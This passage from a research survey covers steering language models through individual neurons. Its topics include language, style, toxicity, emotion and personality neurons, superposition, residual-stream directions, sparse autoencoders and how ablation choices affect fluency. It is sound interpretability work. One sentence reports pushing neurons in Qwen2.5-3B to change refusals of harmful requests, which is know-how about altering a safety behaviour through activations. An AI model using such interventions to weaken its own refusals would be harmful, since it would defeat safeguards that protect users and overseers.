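Lai and colleagues tested whether the overlap matters by comparing style accuracy with the shared neurons left in the set and with them removed. Removing them raised accuracy in 11 of 12 directions, and by 2.6 points on average across all 12. The largest gain was 7.2 points, from Shakespearean to modern English. The exception was democratic to republican, where accuracy fell from 40.9% to 37.5%, even though this pair had the largest overlap.

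When the neurons shared by both styles were zeroed along with the rest, the intervention did worse than the unaltered model in 7 of 12 directions. This makes sense, because zeroing a shared neuron weakens the target style too. When the shared neurons were excluded, the intervention beat the unaltered model in 9 of 12 directions, with an average gain of 1.6 points across all 12. The benefit recurs across most pairs, but much of it comes from avoiding the harm caused by zeroing shared neurons.

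The scores with shared neurons left in are identical to those Lai and colleagues report for LAPE. If the scores without shared neurons come from their own ranking by activation, the two sets differ in how neurons were selected as well as in whether shared ones were removed, so the gain can't be credited to the removal alone.

### Toxicity, with random neurons for comparison

The missing control exists for toxic language. In *Whispering Experts*, Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024) measured how well each neuron detects toxic comments. They took its highest response in each of 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic sentences and computed the AUROC, the chance that a random toxic sentence gets a higher response than a random non-toxic one. The score is 0.5 for a useless detector and 1 for a perfect one. Their "neurons" are the outputs of all linear layers outside attention, so they include more than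 the hidden coordinates.

They compared zeroing the best detectors with damping them, which means multiplying their responses by a number between 0 and 1. In their preferred method, AURA, each neuron has its own factor:

$$\alpha_i = 2\,(1-\text{AUROC}_i)\quad\text{for neurons with AUROC above } 0.5$$

A neuron with an AUROC of 0.55 keeps 90% of its response, while one with 0.9 keeps 20%. The next table gives results for MPT-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. A classifier scored the toxicity of the model's continuations, and perplexity was measured on a fixed set of Wikipedia text.

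| Neurons changed | Intervention | Reduction in toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | | 5.98 |
| Best number, found by search | Set to zero | 1.1-fold | 6.04 |
| Best number, found by search | Multiply by one constant | 2.3-fold | 6.90 |
| All with AUROC above 0.5 | Set to zero | not given | over 1,000 |
| All with AUROC above 0.5 | Multiply by one constant | not given | over 1,000 |
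| All with AUROC above 0.5 | AURA | 1.8-fold | 6.32 |

Suau and colleagues also damped five random sets of neurons. Perplexity got worse, but toxicity hardly changed. This is what we would expect if the selected neurons help to produce toxic text, while interfering with the model generally worsens its predictions. AURA raised perplexity on toxic comments by a median of 193 points but barely raised it on Wikipedia.

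Damping was not better in every model. In Mistral 7B, zeroing reduced toxicity 3.7-fold with a perplexity increase of 0.54, while AURA reduced it 2.2-fold with an increase of 0.72. Zeroing also reduced toxicity more than AURA did in Llama 2, but it lowered accuracy on common-sense questions from 53.1% to 48.9%, while AURA barely changed it. Suau and colleagues note that these models use SwiGLU, the gated block described earlier, but they did not test whether that explains the difference.

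None of these perplexities were measured on the model's own continuations, so they don't show how well those continuations read. In related work on toxicity, *SGM* (2025) applies the AURA rule to models that process images as well as text. *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (2026) removes toxic directions from a model's internal representations instead of damping neurons, and reports that perplexity stays close to normal until the intervention becomes too strong.

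### Recognising an emotion and writing with it

A neuron that helps a model recognise anger in a sentence does not necessarily help it write angrily. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?*, looked for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that respond to one of six emotions or one of four rhetorical devices: metaphor, hyperbole, humour and sarcasm. They kept the 1% with the lowest entropy, as in LAPE.

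However, LAPE divides a neuron's firing rates by their sum before computing the entropy, while the formula printed by Zheng and colleagues uses the rates directly. With their formula, a neuron that fires on 0.1% of tokens for every emotion scores 0.04, and one that fires on 60% of tokens for anger and 5% for each other emotion scores 1.06. The first would be selected ahead of the second, although it doesn't distinguish between emotions. The error may be only in the printed formula, but if the code also contains it, many of the selected neurons may not be specific to anything.

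In the first tests, the model had to classify sentences. Setting a category's neurons to zero unexpectedly raised accuracy for eight of the ten categories, by as much as 10.7 percentage points for humour. Replacing each of these neurons' activations with the average of the layer's other neurons raised accuracy for seven. Zheng and colleagues suspect that other neurons compensate when these are switched off. A poor choice of neurons could also explain why accuracy did not fall, but not why it rose so much.

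They therefore developed adaptive masking, which works in three steps:

1. Rank the neurons by how much their average activation differs between sentences in the target category and other sentences, and take the top 10%.
2. Reduce their activations instead of zeroing them, with a larger cut for neurons that are more active.
3. Check accuracy on a development set. If it has not fallen, make the selection stricter and the cut larger, and try again.

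With this method, accuracy fell for all ten categories, by 4.3 to 14.3 points on the test set and by 6.0 to 14.3 points on other datasets. But the procedure adjusts the intervention until accuracy falls, so almost any set of neurons that matters to the model would be expected to produce a fall. The results on new datasets show that the harm carries over to other sentences, but not that it is specific to one emotion. Showing that would require running the same search on random neurons and measuring the effect on the other emotions. Zheng and colleagues call the method "causal validation" in the preprint and, more safely, "functional validation" in the abstract of the published version.

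In the induction tests, Zheng and colleagues raised the target neurons by a multiple of their average activation on target sentences while the model read a sentence outside the target category. The model then wrongly put more sentences in the target category, such as labelling a sentence angry when it wasn't. This happened for both emotions and rhetorical devices. A bias towards answering "anger" would produce the same result.

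In another test, adding activations from rhetoric neurons usually helped the model recognise emotions, although adding those from humour neurons made it worse at recognising happiness and surprise. All of these results concern recognition. Zheng and colleagues did not score the emotion, rhetoric or fluency of any text the model wrote, so we can't conclude from the study that the neurons control writing style.

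Ordinary deactivation worked better in models that take speech as input. In *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026) found that switching off the neurons for one emotion in three such models mainly harmed recognition of that emotion. This result, too, concerns recognition rather than writing style.

*Atomic Literary Styling* (Enkhbayar, 2025) is the one direct attempt to test whether neurons that respond to literary prose also help produce it, but its evidence is weak. It looked for neurons in GPT-2 that distinguish Herman Melville's story "Bartleby, the Scrivener" from imitations by GPT-4. Zeroing 50 of them while the model wrote raised the model's style score from 0.79 to 1.00, which suggests that neurons can respond to literary prose without helping to produce it. However, the test used only three prompts,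 all from the story, and measured style by surface features such as word length and the number of commas. The paper's text also gives the largest difference between the two kinds of prose as 1.4 standard deviations, while its tables give 3.12.

### Personality

Personality studies do measure generated text. In *Neuron-based Personality Trait Induction in Large Language Models*, Deng, Tang and colleagues (2024) studied the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extroversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). They had Llama 3 8B Instruct answer questions under opposite prompts, such as descriptions of an extrovert and an introvert. They labeled a neuron as an extroversion neuron if the share of tokens it fired on was at least 10 percentage points higher in the extrovert's answers. This gave about 20,000 neurons, far more than in most studies of language neurons.

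To make the model extroverted without such a prompt, they held the introverted neurons at zero or below and raised the extroverted ones:

$$a' = a + \gamma\, a_{95}\, f(\delta),\qquad f(\delta)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(|\delta|-0.15)}}$$

Here $a_{95}$ is the 95th percentile of the neuron's normal activations, $\delta$ is the difference in firing rate, and $\gamma$ sets the dose. At the usual dose of $\gamma = 1.4$, a neuron whose firing rate differs by 10 points gets an extra $0.53\,a_{95}$, and one whose rate differs by 30 points gets an extra $1.14\,a_{95}$.

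A language model scored how strongly each answer expressed the trait and how fluent it was. The scores below are averaged over the five traits and have a maximum of 10, because each is the sum of the scores for a trait's two opposite poles.

| Method | Trait | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| One-adjective prompt | 8.39 | 9.94 |
| Detailed prompt | 9.43 | 9.92 |
| Neurons | 9.43 | 9.86 |
| Adding a direction to the residual stream | 8.20 | 8.87 |
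| Further training | 9.61 | 9.84 |

Changing neurons was as effective as a detailed prompt, with almost no loss of fluency. The loss was small partly because Deng and colleagues chose the strongest dose that kept fluency roughly level with prompting. Larger doses strengthened the trait further but made the text less fluent, as did including more neurons.

Deng and colleagues' test of the weighting function $f$ is more informative. When they removed it, every selected neuron got the full increase, including those only weakly linked to the trait. Trait scores changed little, but fluency fell considerably for most traits. Increasing the weakly linked neurons therefore seems to harm fluency more than it strengthens the trait. They did not change random neurons for comparison, so it is unclear whether changing the more strongly linked neurons harms fluency less than changing an arbitrary set would.

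In *Beyond Static Personas*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) select separate neurons for 30 topics, such as money or relationships, and give more weight to the topics closest to the question. On the same benchmark, this raised the trait score from 9.43 to 9.59, while fluency was practically unchanged at 9.87. They also found that deactivating more of the neurons for the opposite trait made the text less fluent.

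Both methods affected other skills. In Deng and colleagues' study, making the model neurotic lowered its accuracy on common-sense questions from 76.5% to 69.5%, and its explanations became anxious and unsure. In Wei and colleagues' study, accuracy on arithmetic problems fell from 78.8% to 70.4% when they made the model less conscientious and to 69.3% when they made it less open. Some of this could be unintended damage from changing the neurons, but a careless character might also get more sums wrong.

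### A distant tone

The same ambiguity arises in *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models* (Chawla and Dhiman, 2026), which changed the tone of a chat character with one neuron. Chawla and Dhiman chose the neuron by comparing activations on eight pairs of handwritten replies, with one guarded and one eager reply in each pair. While Qwen3.5-4B wrote, they added a constant to the neuron's activation, large enough that the vector added to the residual stream was 30% as long as a typical residual stream vector.

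Three language models rated how distant the replies were, from 1 to 5, without knowing which intervention had produced them. Their averages were 1.1 to 1.2 for the unaltered model, 1.2 to 2.0 for three random neurons in the same layer at the same dose, and 2.6 to 3.0 for the chosen neuron. The random neurons had some effect, but a much smaller one. These effect sizes are rough because there were only nine prompts, with three samples of each.

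Coherence fell from about 4.9 out of 5 to between 4.2 and 4.6. However, off-topic replies counted as incoherent on the raters' scale, and a distant character may well avoid the topic. When asked for 9 times 6, the steered character sometimes answered "Who cares about math". It gave the right number in one of three trials at this dose, compared with eight of nine for the random neurons, but every number it gave was correct.

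## Can a single neuron control a trait?

The distant tone in Qwen3.5-4B came from one neuron, but most experiments on language have changed hundreds or thousands of neurons at once. A few studies have looked for single neurons that control a trait, and their results seem to disagree.

### Two early examples

The best-known case predates the transformer. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained a recurrent network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. The network read text one character at a time and carried forward a memory of 4,096 numbers, one of which tracked whether a review was favourable. A threshold on that number alone classified 92.3% of film reviews correctly, compared with 92.9% for a classifier that used all 4,096.

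The three researchers then fixed this number while the network generated text. A positive value produced favourable reviews and a negative value produced complaints, although the complaints sometimes contained positive sentences. They published samples but did not measure how often the intervention worked or whether it made the text less fluent. The number became known as the sentiment neuron, but it is part of a recurrent memory rather than the hidden layer of a feed-forward block.

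Donnelly and Roegiest questioned the sentiment neuron's importance in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* (2019). Removing the neuron hardly affected how well a classifier detected sentiment, and a classifier that used 100 random neurons did better than one that used the sentiment neuron alone. Information about sentiment was therefore spread widely through the model's memory. These results are compatible with the writing experiment, because a neuron can be sufficient to steer a trait without being necessary for it.

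In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues found a neuron in a small Pythia transformer that was active almost only in French text. Ablating it made the model worse at predicting French and hardly affected other languages. The neuron therefore contributed to the model's French, but worse predictions fall far short of losing the language. The test also did not show whether amplifying the neuron would make the model write French.

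### Many language neurons, and one that switches the language

Arora and colleagues looked for language neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct while tracing how it finds opposites. They used 54 prompts to ask for the opposites of six words, such as "big" and "hot", in nine languages. For each prompt, they used RelP to calculate how much every neuron contributed to the combined score of the five most likely next tokens, and kept neurons that contributed at least 0.5%. They then checked how well they could identify the prompt's language from each neuron's contribution.

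Arora and colleagues found no neuron that controlled the output language by itself, although hundreds identified a language almost perfectly. These neurons were spread through the whole model, with a large peak in the final layers. One neuron in the last layer contributed 24% of the combined score on Hindi prompts and nothing on the others. Most were far weaker, and the largest contributions listed for Chinese and Spanish were 3% and 1.5%. The researchers suggest that each neuron may handle one part of the work, such as producing a certain part of speech in one language. They published no results from steering these neurons, so the evidence that none controls the output language alone is indirect.

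The same model does have single neurons that can change an answer. Arora and colleagues could change the top answer from a state's capital to the state itself in most of their 50 questions by scaling one neuron in layer 23, using factors between 0 and 2.

In *Leverage Is Not Reach*, Hongliang Liu reports that neuron 347 in layer 25 of Qwen3-4B, a 36-layer model, controls the output language. Liu asked the model 12 questions in English and added a multiple of this neuron's output vector to the residual stream, which in this model has the same effect as setting the neuron's activation. The model answered all 12 in Chinese. It answered "What is a computer?" with a sensible definition entirely in Chinese, even when the prompt told it to answer only in English.

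The neuron has this effect only when its output vector is subtracted, and only if the push is strong. Liu had to subtract a vector about a third as long as the residual stream vector to change the language reliably, and the text collapsed when the subtracted vector was about one and a half times as long. Ten random neurons from the same layer, pushed equally hard relative to the residual stream, left the model writing fluent English. That is good evidence that the effect is not general disruption, but with only ten neurons tested, the result is compatible with up to 28% of the neurons in the layer having the same effect.

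The neuron may only need to influence the first few tokens. In the normal range of doses, the first token was already Chinese. When Liu stopped the intervention partway through, the model continued in Chinese in 83% to 100% of cases. When the model was given a Chinese opening without any intervention, it continued in Chinese on 11 of 12 prompts. So the neuron can determine which language an answer starts in, and the text already written then mostly keeps the answer in that language.

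### Do the two findings conflict?

The two studies differ in almost every respect:

| | Arora and colleagues | Liu |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Qwen3-4B |
| Task | Name an opposite, in nine languages | Answer 12 questions in English |
| Search method | Contribution to the next token at the neuron's usual activation | Difference in activation between contrasting prompts, then a test by intervention |
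| Dose | No steering results for language neurons | Added vector at least about a third as long as the residual stream vector |
| Finding | Hundreds of language neurons, none in control alone | One neuron that switches English to Chinese |

The search methods alone could explain the different results. A neuron that is almost inactive gets an attribution score near zero, no matter how much turning it up could change the output. Most of the neurons that Liu studied normally add very little to the residual stream. The language-switching neuron also has a tiny gradient, in the bottom few percent of the ranking. Liu's explanation is that its output vector shifts the residual stream in a way that later layers amplify, rather than directly promoting Chinese tokens. A method that selects neurons for their large contributions to the next token would probably miss it.

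Attribution can still help find single neurons that matter. Arora and colleagues used it to find the neuron that changes capitals into states. Liu tested only the simple local gradient and makes no claim about more elaborate methods such as integrated gradients.

The models may also differ. In the steering test described earlier, the neurons chosen by LAPE moved Qwen3 4B out of English in 37% of cases but Llama 3.1 8B in under 1%. Qwen's training data probably contains much more Chinese than Llama's, so Qwen may switch to Chinese more easily. No one has published a comparison that settles how much this matters. One could test this by running Liu's search on Llama 3.1, or by pushing Arora and colleagues' language neurons equally hard.

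The findings are compatible. Arora and colleagues found no neuron in Llama that determines the language at its usual activation. Liu found that forcing one neuron in Qwen to an unusual activation is enough to switch English to Chinese. This does not show that the neuron normally determines whether Qwen writes in Chinese, or that a similar neuron exists for French.

Not every behaviour has such a neuron. Liu found one in Llama 3.1 8B that changes addition to multiplication, so the model completes "3+4=" with 12. But none of 1,200 neurons tested made the model answer in JSON, a structured data format, instead of prose. A wider search of 57,344 neurons found several that made it write an opening brace, but none that produced valid JSON on most prompts. A search for a neuron that reverses the order of a sorted list also failed. The choice between two languages or two arithmetic operations may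 be easier to control with one neuron because the model can already do both and only has to pick one.

### Superposition and redundancy

Superposition and polysemanticity help to explain why a single neuron sometimes matters but often doesn't. In superposition, a model represents more features than it has neurons, where a feature is a property of the text such as "this is French". The model gives each feature a pattern of activity over several neurons and reuses the same neurons in different patterns. Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that small networks learn to do this when features are rare enough that they seldom occur together. Superposition is one reason why neurons can be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features.

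Suppose a layer has four neurons and represents six features, each by a different pair of neurons. Neurons 1 and 2 together represent French. Later layers respond to a feature only when both of its neurons are active. Raising neuron 1 alone turns on nothing, because it supplies only half of the pattern for French and for two other features. Raising neurons 1 and 2 turns on only French, because the four other patterns that include one of them are still half complete. If the experimenter also raises neuron 3 by mistake, that one neuron turns on two unrelated features.

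Redundancy, where several neurons do the same job, makes different predictions:

| Intervention | If features are in superposition | If neurons are redundant |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off one neuron | Some harm to several features | Almost no harm, because others take over |
| Push one neuron hard | Side effects on other features, and perhaps no clear effect on the target | The trait can appear without side effects |
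| Switch off thousands | The trait weakens and other abilities suffer | Little harm until few backups remain, then a sharp loss |
| Push thousands | The trait appears, with side effects that grow with each badly chosen neuron | A strong effect, with most of the neurons unnecessary |

Real models seem to have both, along with some neurons that mostly serve one feature. Gurnee and colleagues concluded that early layers use combinations of neurons in superposition, for example to recognise compound words, while middle layers have neurons that seem dedicated to a context such as a language. In Deng and colleagues' personality experiments, giving the full increase to neurons weakly linked to a trait harmed fluency and did little to strengthen the trait, which fits the bottom row of the table.

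The language-switching neuron looks more like a dedicated neuron, because the answers stayed fluent and on topic. But the result is also compatible with superposition, if the neuron's other features weren't needed to answer the 12 simple questions. Liu claims only that the model kept the abilities needed for these tasks.

For refusals of harmful requests, Liu found that pushing two neurons with the same effect worked worse than pushing one when each neuron got the same large push, contrary to what simple redundancy would predict. The neurons' output vectors pointed in different directions, so the pushes interfered and the text collapsed. After a search for suitable doses, however, two neurons together raised the success rate in Qwen2.5-3B from 83% to 100%. More neurons can therefore help, but only if each dose is chosen with the others in mind.

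### Directions in the residual stream

If traits are spread over many neurons, it may be better to steer with the pattern as a whole. The usual way is to find a direction in the residual stream. In the difference-of-means method, researchers average the residual stream vectors $r$ over texts with the trait, subtract the average over texts without it, and add a multiple of the result while the model writes:

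$$d=\text{mean}(r\mid\text{target})-\text{mean}(r\mid\text{other}),\qquad r'=r+\kappa d$$

Adding $b_i$ to each chosen neuron in a layer also moves the stream, by $\sum_i b_i v_i$. With one neuron, the experimenter can only choose how far to move along its output vector $v_i$. A few hundred neurons can approximate many more directions, and $d$ can point anywhere. A direction can therefore match the typical difference between two languages more closely than a single neuron can, but it gives less evidence about which components of the model produce that difference.

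In the test with simple questions by Gurgurov and colleagues, adding to neurons reached 55.4% and difference of means 51.2%. When they used difference of means without switching off the source language's neurons, its success rate rose from 28.5% to 37.5% as they increased the share of selected neurons from 1% to 5%. A vector added to the whole residual stream would not depend on that share, so they probably applied the difference only to the selected neurons. If so, both methods change the same neurons and differ mainly in whether they subtract each neuron's average in the other languages before adding. Where that average is positive, subtracting it weakens the push, which could account for much of the four-point gap.

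*CLaS-Bench* (2026), a later benchmark with the same first author, found the reverse order. It tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in 32 languages and scored each method from 0 to 100. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of answers in the right language and the answers' relevance, as judged by another language model. A method that always gets the language right but earns half marks for relevance scores 67.

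| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Difference of means in the residual stream | 84.5 |
| Neurons chosen by LAPE | 80.1 |
| Prompt in English that names the language | 67.7 |
| Prompt in the target language | 67.3 |
| Direction from a trained classifier | 48.6 |
| Difference of means over sparse-autoencoder features | 42.3 |

The residual-stream direction scored above 90 in 19 of the 32 languages. Neurons came a close second and did much better than prompting, although their results varied more between languages. Directions from trained classifiers did much worse than the difference of averages, and *CLaS-Bench* suggests that the classifiers may have fitted quirks of their training data. A direction that separates two languages well doesn't necessarily control which one the model writes in.

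### Features from sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo superposition. It rewrites a vector from the model as a sum of learned directions, one for each of its features, with only a few features active at a time:

$$r=\sum_k f_k\, d_k+\text{error}$$

Here $f_k$ is the activation of feature $k$ and $d_k$ its fixed direction. To steer, researchers change some of the $f_k$ and convert the result back into the model's activations. In the four-neuron example, an ideal autoencoder would have six features, including one for French that corresponds to neurons 1 and 2 together. Changing a single feature could then control a single trait, which no single neuron can do.

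*Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025) tested this in Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters. It changed the three features that differed most between languages, one at a time, and reported the best result. In a comparison with prompting, the four scores for the best feature ranged from 0.85 to 0.98. The method worked much better in later layers than in early ones. Reporting only the best of three features makes the method look more reliable than it would be for someone who had to choose a feature in advance.

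Features did badly in *CLaS-Bench*, where the intervention changed them according to their average difference between languages instead of picking one. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) builds its language vectors the same way, averaging feature activations over all the tokens in a language and subtracting the average for the others. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, points out that trained autoencoders were available for only five layers of the model used in the benchmark. It also notes that the benchmark added the error term back after each change, so information lost by the autoencoder can't simply explain the gap. The poor results could come from the quality of the learned features or from how well they cover the 32 languages, and the benchmark does not separate these.

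Neurons compare more favourably with these features for analysing a model than many researchers expected. Using RelP as the attribution method, Arora and colleagues needed about as few neurons as features to account for subject-verb agreement. Using neurons also avoids training an extra network and leaves no error term to explain. Features should have the greatest advantage for steering where superposition is strongest, but none of these language experiments tests that directly.

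### Pushing only as far as needed

Adding to neurons and adding a difference of means have a common weakness. The size of the push is fixed in advance, so the model gets the same push whether it is writing English or has already switched to Japanese. Michaelov, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Language Generation in Multilingual Models*, try to avoid this with optimal control, which here means finding the smallest change that meets a target. They train a simple classifier at each layer to tell the source language from the target language. If $w$ is the classifier's direction and $p$ is the required probability of the target language, the change to the residual stream is

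$$\theta=\frac{\ln\frac{p}{1-p}-w\cdot r}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\;w$$

when the classifier's probability is below $p$, and zero otherwise. Suppose $w\cdot r$ is −2, which means a probability of 0.12, and $p$ is 0.9. The method then moves the vector just far enough to raise $w\cdot r$ to 2.2. If the model is already writing in the target language and $w\cdot r$ is 5, the method does nothing.

In the test, eight models read stories in one language and wrote the last sentence in another, with no instruction to switch. The languages were English, Spanish, Hindi and Chinese. A sentence counted as a success only if it was in the right language, was well formed, and was closer in meaning to a plausible ending than to an implausible one. Optimal control beat difference of means in five models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The two methods did about equally well in Qwen3 8B, and difference of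 means did better in EuroLLM 9B and Gemma 3 1B. Optimal control used the same setting in all five models where it did better, even though Michaelov and colleagues had chosen the best layer for difference of means separately in each.

The smallest sufficient change could still be large. In most models, the best setting required the classifier to give the source language a probability of at most one in 100 million, which corresponds to raising $w\cdot r$ to about 18. The method also depends on the classifier's direction affecting the output. Michaelov and colleagues suspect this is why it was hard to move EuroLLM and Gemma out of English with this method. They did not test changing neurons, so it is not known whether optimal control would also do better than that on this stricter measure.

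## Why does fluency fall, and how is the loss measured?

Changing a neuron's value can make text less fluent in several ways, and most interventions probably do so in more than one. The neuron may have had other functions, which the change disrupts. Its new value may be one that later layers rarely receive, or a constant that no longer helps distinguish one word from the next. The intervention may also favour words with the intended trait where the grammar requires other words. Because the model continues from its own text, one bad word can also lead to more.

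### Causes of the damage

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured how much switching off neurons important to one task harms performance on others. They selected the neurons that mattered most for each of six tasks, such as addition and science questions, in five models of up to 4 billion parameters. Switching off a task's own neurons lowered accuracy by 27 to 29 percentage points more, on average, than switching off another task's neurons. The neurons were fairly specific to their tasks, but not completely. In Gemma 2 2B, switching off another task's neurons still lowered accuracy on four of the tasks by 26% to 31% of its original level. All six tasks had short answers, so the experiment doesn't show how this damage affects fluency.

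The replacement value can itself cause harm. Li and Janson distinguish between deletion, which removes information about the present text, and spoofing, which inserts false information. A spoofed value may make the model process the text as if it were a different one. It may also conflict with the outputs of other components, so that later layers receive a combination that never occurred in training. A combination can be rare even when each value is normal, as when French neurons are at their usual French level while the model reads English. That would explain why Rahmanisa and colleagues found that amplifying a language's neurons did little harm in that language and much more in others.

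If unfamiliar activations cause the damage, moving them back towards familiar ones should improve the text. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) tested this by training a second model on a language model's natural activations and using it to correct steered ones. This improved the trade-off between fluency and the strength of the intended concept in Llama 8B. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) also reports that the same push produced more fluent text when steered activations stayed close to their normal range. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) tested steering on questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Outputs were more natural when steering moved activations along the curved path that natural activations follow than when it moved them in a straight line.

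Together, these three experiments are the best evidence for any of the causes. They steered with directions instead of single neurons, but a neuron also acts by adding a direction to the residual stream. *Why Steering Works* (2026) gives a mathematical account along the same lines, though it assumes rather than derives that text becomes less reliable as activations move away from natural ones.

The evidence that constant activations harm fluency by removing variation is less direct. Suppose a neuron's activation in French is 3 before a noun and 1 elsewhere. Fixing it at 2 gives later layers the same signal in both places, so they lose information about whether a noun comes next. Kojima and colleagues got lower BLEU scores when they fixed German neurons, which fits this explanation but could have other causes.

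A push towards a trait can also override grammar. In the two-token example, each unit of activation adds 0.8 to the score of "le". Suppose the model has just written "le", and the noun "chat" now leads a second "le" by 3 points. An activation of 2 adds 1.6 to the score of "le", so "chat" still wins. An activation of 5 adds 4, so the model writes "le le". A moderate push therefore changes words mainly where the grammar leaves a choice, while a strong one also changes them where it doesn't. Lai and colleagues suspected this kind of effect in their style-steered sentences.

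A small error rate matters more in long texts. If each token has a 1% chance of starting an error from which the model does not recover, 63% of 100-token texts will contain one. Repetition is especially hard to escape. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022) added copies of a text's last four tokens to its end and found that a GPT model assigned them higher and higher probabilities as the copies accumulated. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) steered eight models towards 60 concepts, such as individual colours. When steering brought the concept into the text, fluency fell considerably, and repetition within the text explained at least part of the loss.

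### Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation

To remove a neuron's information, experimenters have to replace its activation with another value, and that value may cause part of the damage they measure. Zero is the obvious choice, and in a ReLU block it is the ordinary "off" state. But in a gated block, a neuron's usual activation may not be zero, and negative activations can carry information. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) selected neurons by the shape of their activation distributions. When it changed 2% of neurons, turning negative activations positive did more damage than removing the positive ones.

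Later layers can also depend on a contribution that never changes. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) subtracted the average activation vector, which is the same for every text, from Phi-2's activations as the model ran. Subtracting it in one place changed the next-token probabilities by 0.27 to 1.43 nats of KL divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, while subtracting it at every measured layer from layer 6 on changed them by 4.38 nats. The paper attributes this to the constant part of the activation vector, which it says keeps most neurons in a layer off by default. Zeroing a neuron with a large average activation removes some of this constant part, so it may disturb later neurons even if the zeroed neuron conveyed nothing about the text.

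Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, show how the replacement value can change a conclusion. They examined a tiny hand-built transformer that calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every text. The connection therefore seems unnecessary when its value is replaced with one from another text, which changes nothing, but essential when the value is replaced with zero, which destroys the position information.

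The same logic applies to language neurons, where mean ablation tests different things depending on which text is averaged. Replacing a neuron's activation with its average over French text keeps the signal that the text is French, while using its average over other languages removes that signal.

Optimal ablation replaces a component's output with the constant that does the least harm, which Li and Janson find by gradient descent. They tested it in GPT-2 small on sentences where the model has to name the correct one of two people, replacing one attention head or feed-forward block at a time. For the median component, the best constant did 11% as much damage as zero, 33% as much as the mean and 18% as much as a resampled value. The best constant carries no information about the text, so the extra damage from the other replacements must come from spoofing, which accounts for almost nine tenths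 of the total damage from zero. These results are for whole components in one small model, and the share could be quite different for a scattered set of neurons.

In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama replaced the activations of a random half of the neurons at once and measured how often the model's top choice was the correct next token. Their "neurons" are coordinates inside attention, not in the feed-forward block, and most have activations centred on zero.

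| Replacement value | OPT 1.3B (%) | Mistral 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1 | 60.1 |
| The neuron's most common value | 44.5 | 51.3 |
| Mean | 42.4 | 49.7 |
| Zero | 41.8 | 48.0 |
| Resampled from unrelated input | 26.0 to 29.9 | 17.9 to 27.0 |

Here resampling was much worse than setting activations to zero, but in Li and Janson's test it was usually better. The difference probably depends on the activations' normal values and on where the resampled values come from. Pochinkov and colleagues took theirs from random characters, random tokens or machine-written text, whereas Li and Janson took theirs from other sentences of the same task. Setting activations to zero also seems to work unusually badly in GPT-2.

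*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) supports this explanation. The study switched off the 1% of units most involved in various grammatical rules, once by setting them to zero and once by setting them to an average value, and compared the losses in accuracy. In Llama, Mistral and three other models, the two sets of losses correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. Average activations in these models were close to zero, so the two interventions were nearly the same. In GPT-2, where averages are often far from zero, the correlation was 0.541.

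Li and Subramani regard zero as an arbitrary value, so they reran their main tests with mean ablation, which sets each neuron to its average over altered versions of the task's prompts. The accuracy losses under zero and mean ablation had a correlation of 0.86 or 0.80, depending on the attribution method used to select the neurons. They also calculated how much more accuracy was lost by ablating the selected neurons than by ablating random ones, as a share of the original accuracy. With one attribution method, this share was 0.49 under both kinds of ablation. With the other, it was 0.50 under zero ablation and 0.45 under mean ablation.

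The conclusions held under mean ablation, although the neurons looked more specific than under zero ablation. The gap between the harm from ablating a task's own neurons and the harm from ablating another task's rose from 29 to 36 percentage points with one attribution method and from 27 to 31 with the other. Some of the apparent damage to other tasks may have come from setting neurons to zero rather than from losing their functions.

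*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) found little difference between replacing the output of attention heads with zero and replacing it with the mean. Switching off five heads in Llama 3.1 8B lowered its score on arithmetic word problems by 41% with zero and 36% with the mean, a difference within the margin of error. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) found that the mean gave more variable results than zero in models that score other models' answers.

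The choice probably matters more for language neurons than these last results suggest. Researchers select these neurons because their activations differ between languages, so their average activation depends heavily on the text. As described earlier, setting one group of English neurons to zero had almost no effect on English, while setting them to their average in other languages had a large effect.

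### How the text breaks down

*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed classification of damaged output. It adapts a clinical checklist for aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, to written text. The researchers damaged five models with about a billion parameters each, from the Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 families. Each lesion set 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the weights in one matrix of one layer to zero. They tested seven matrices per layer, four in attention and three in the feed-forward block.

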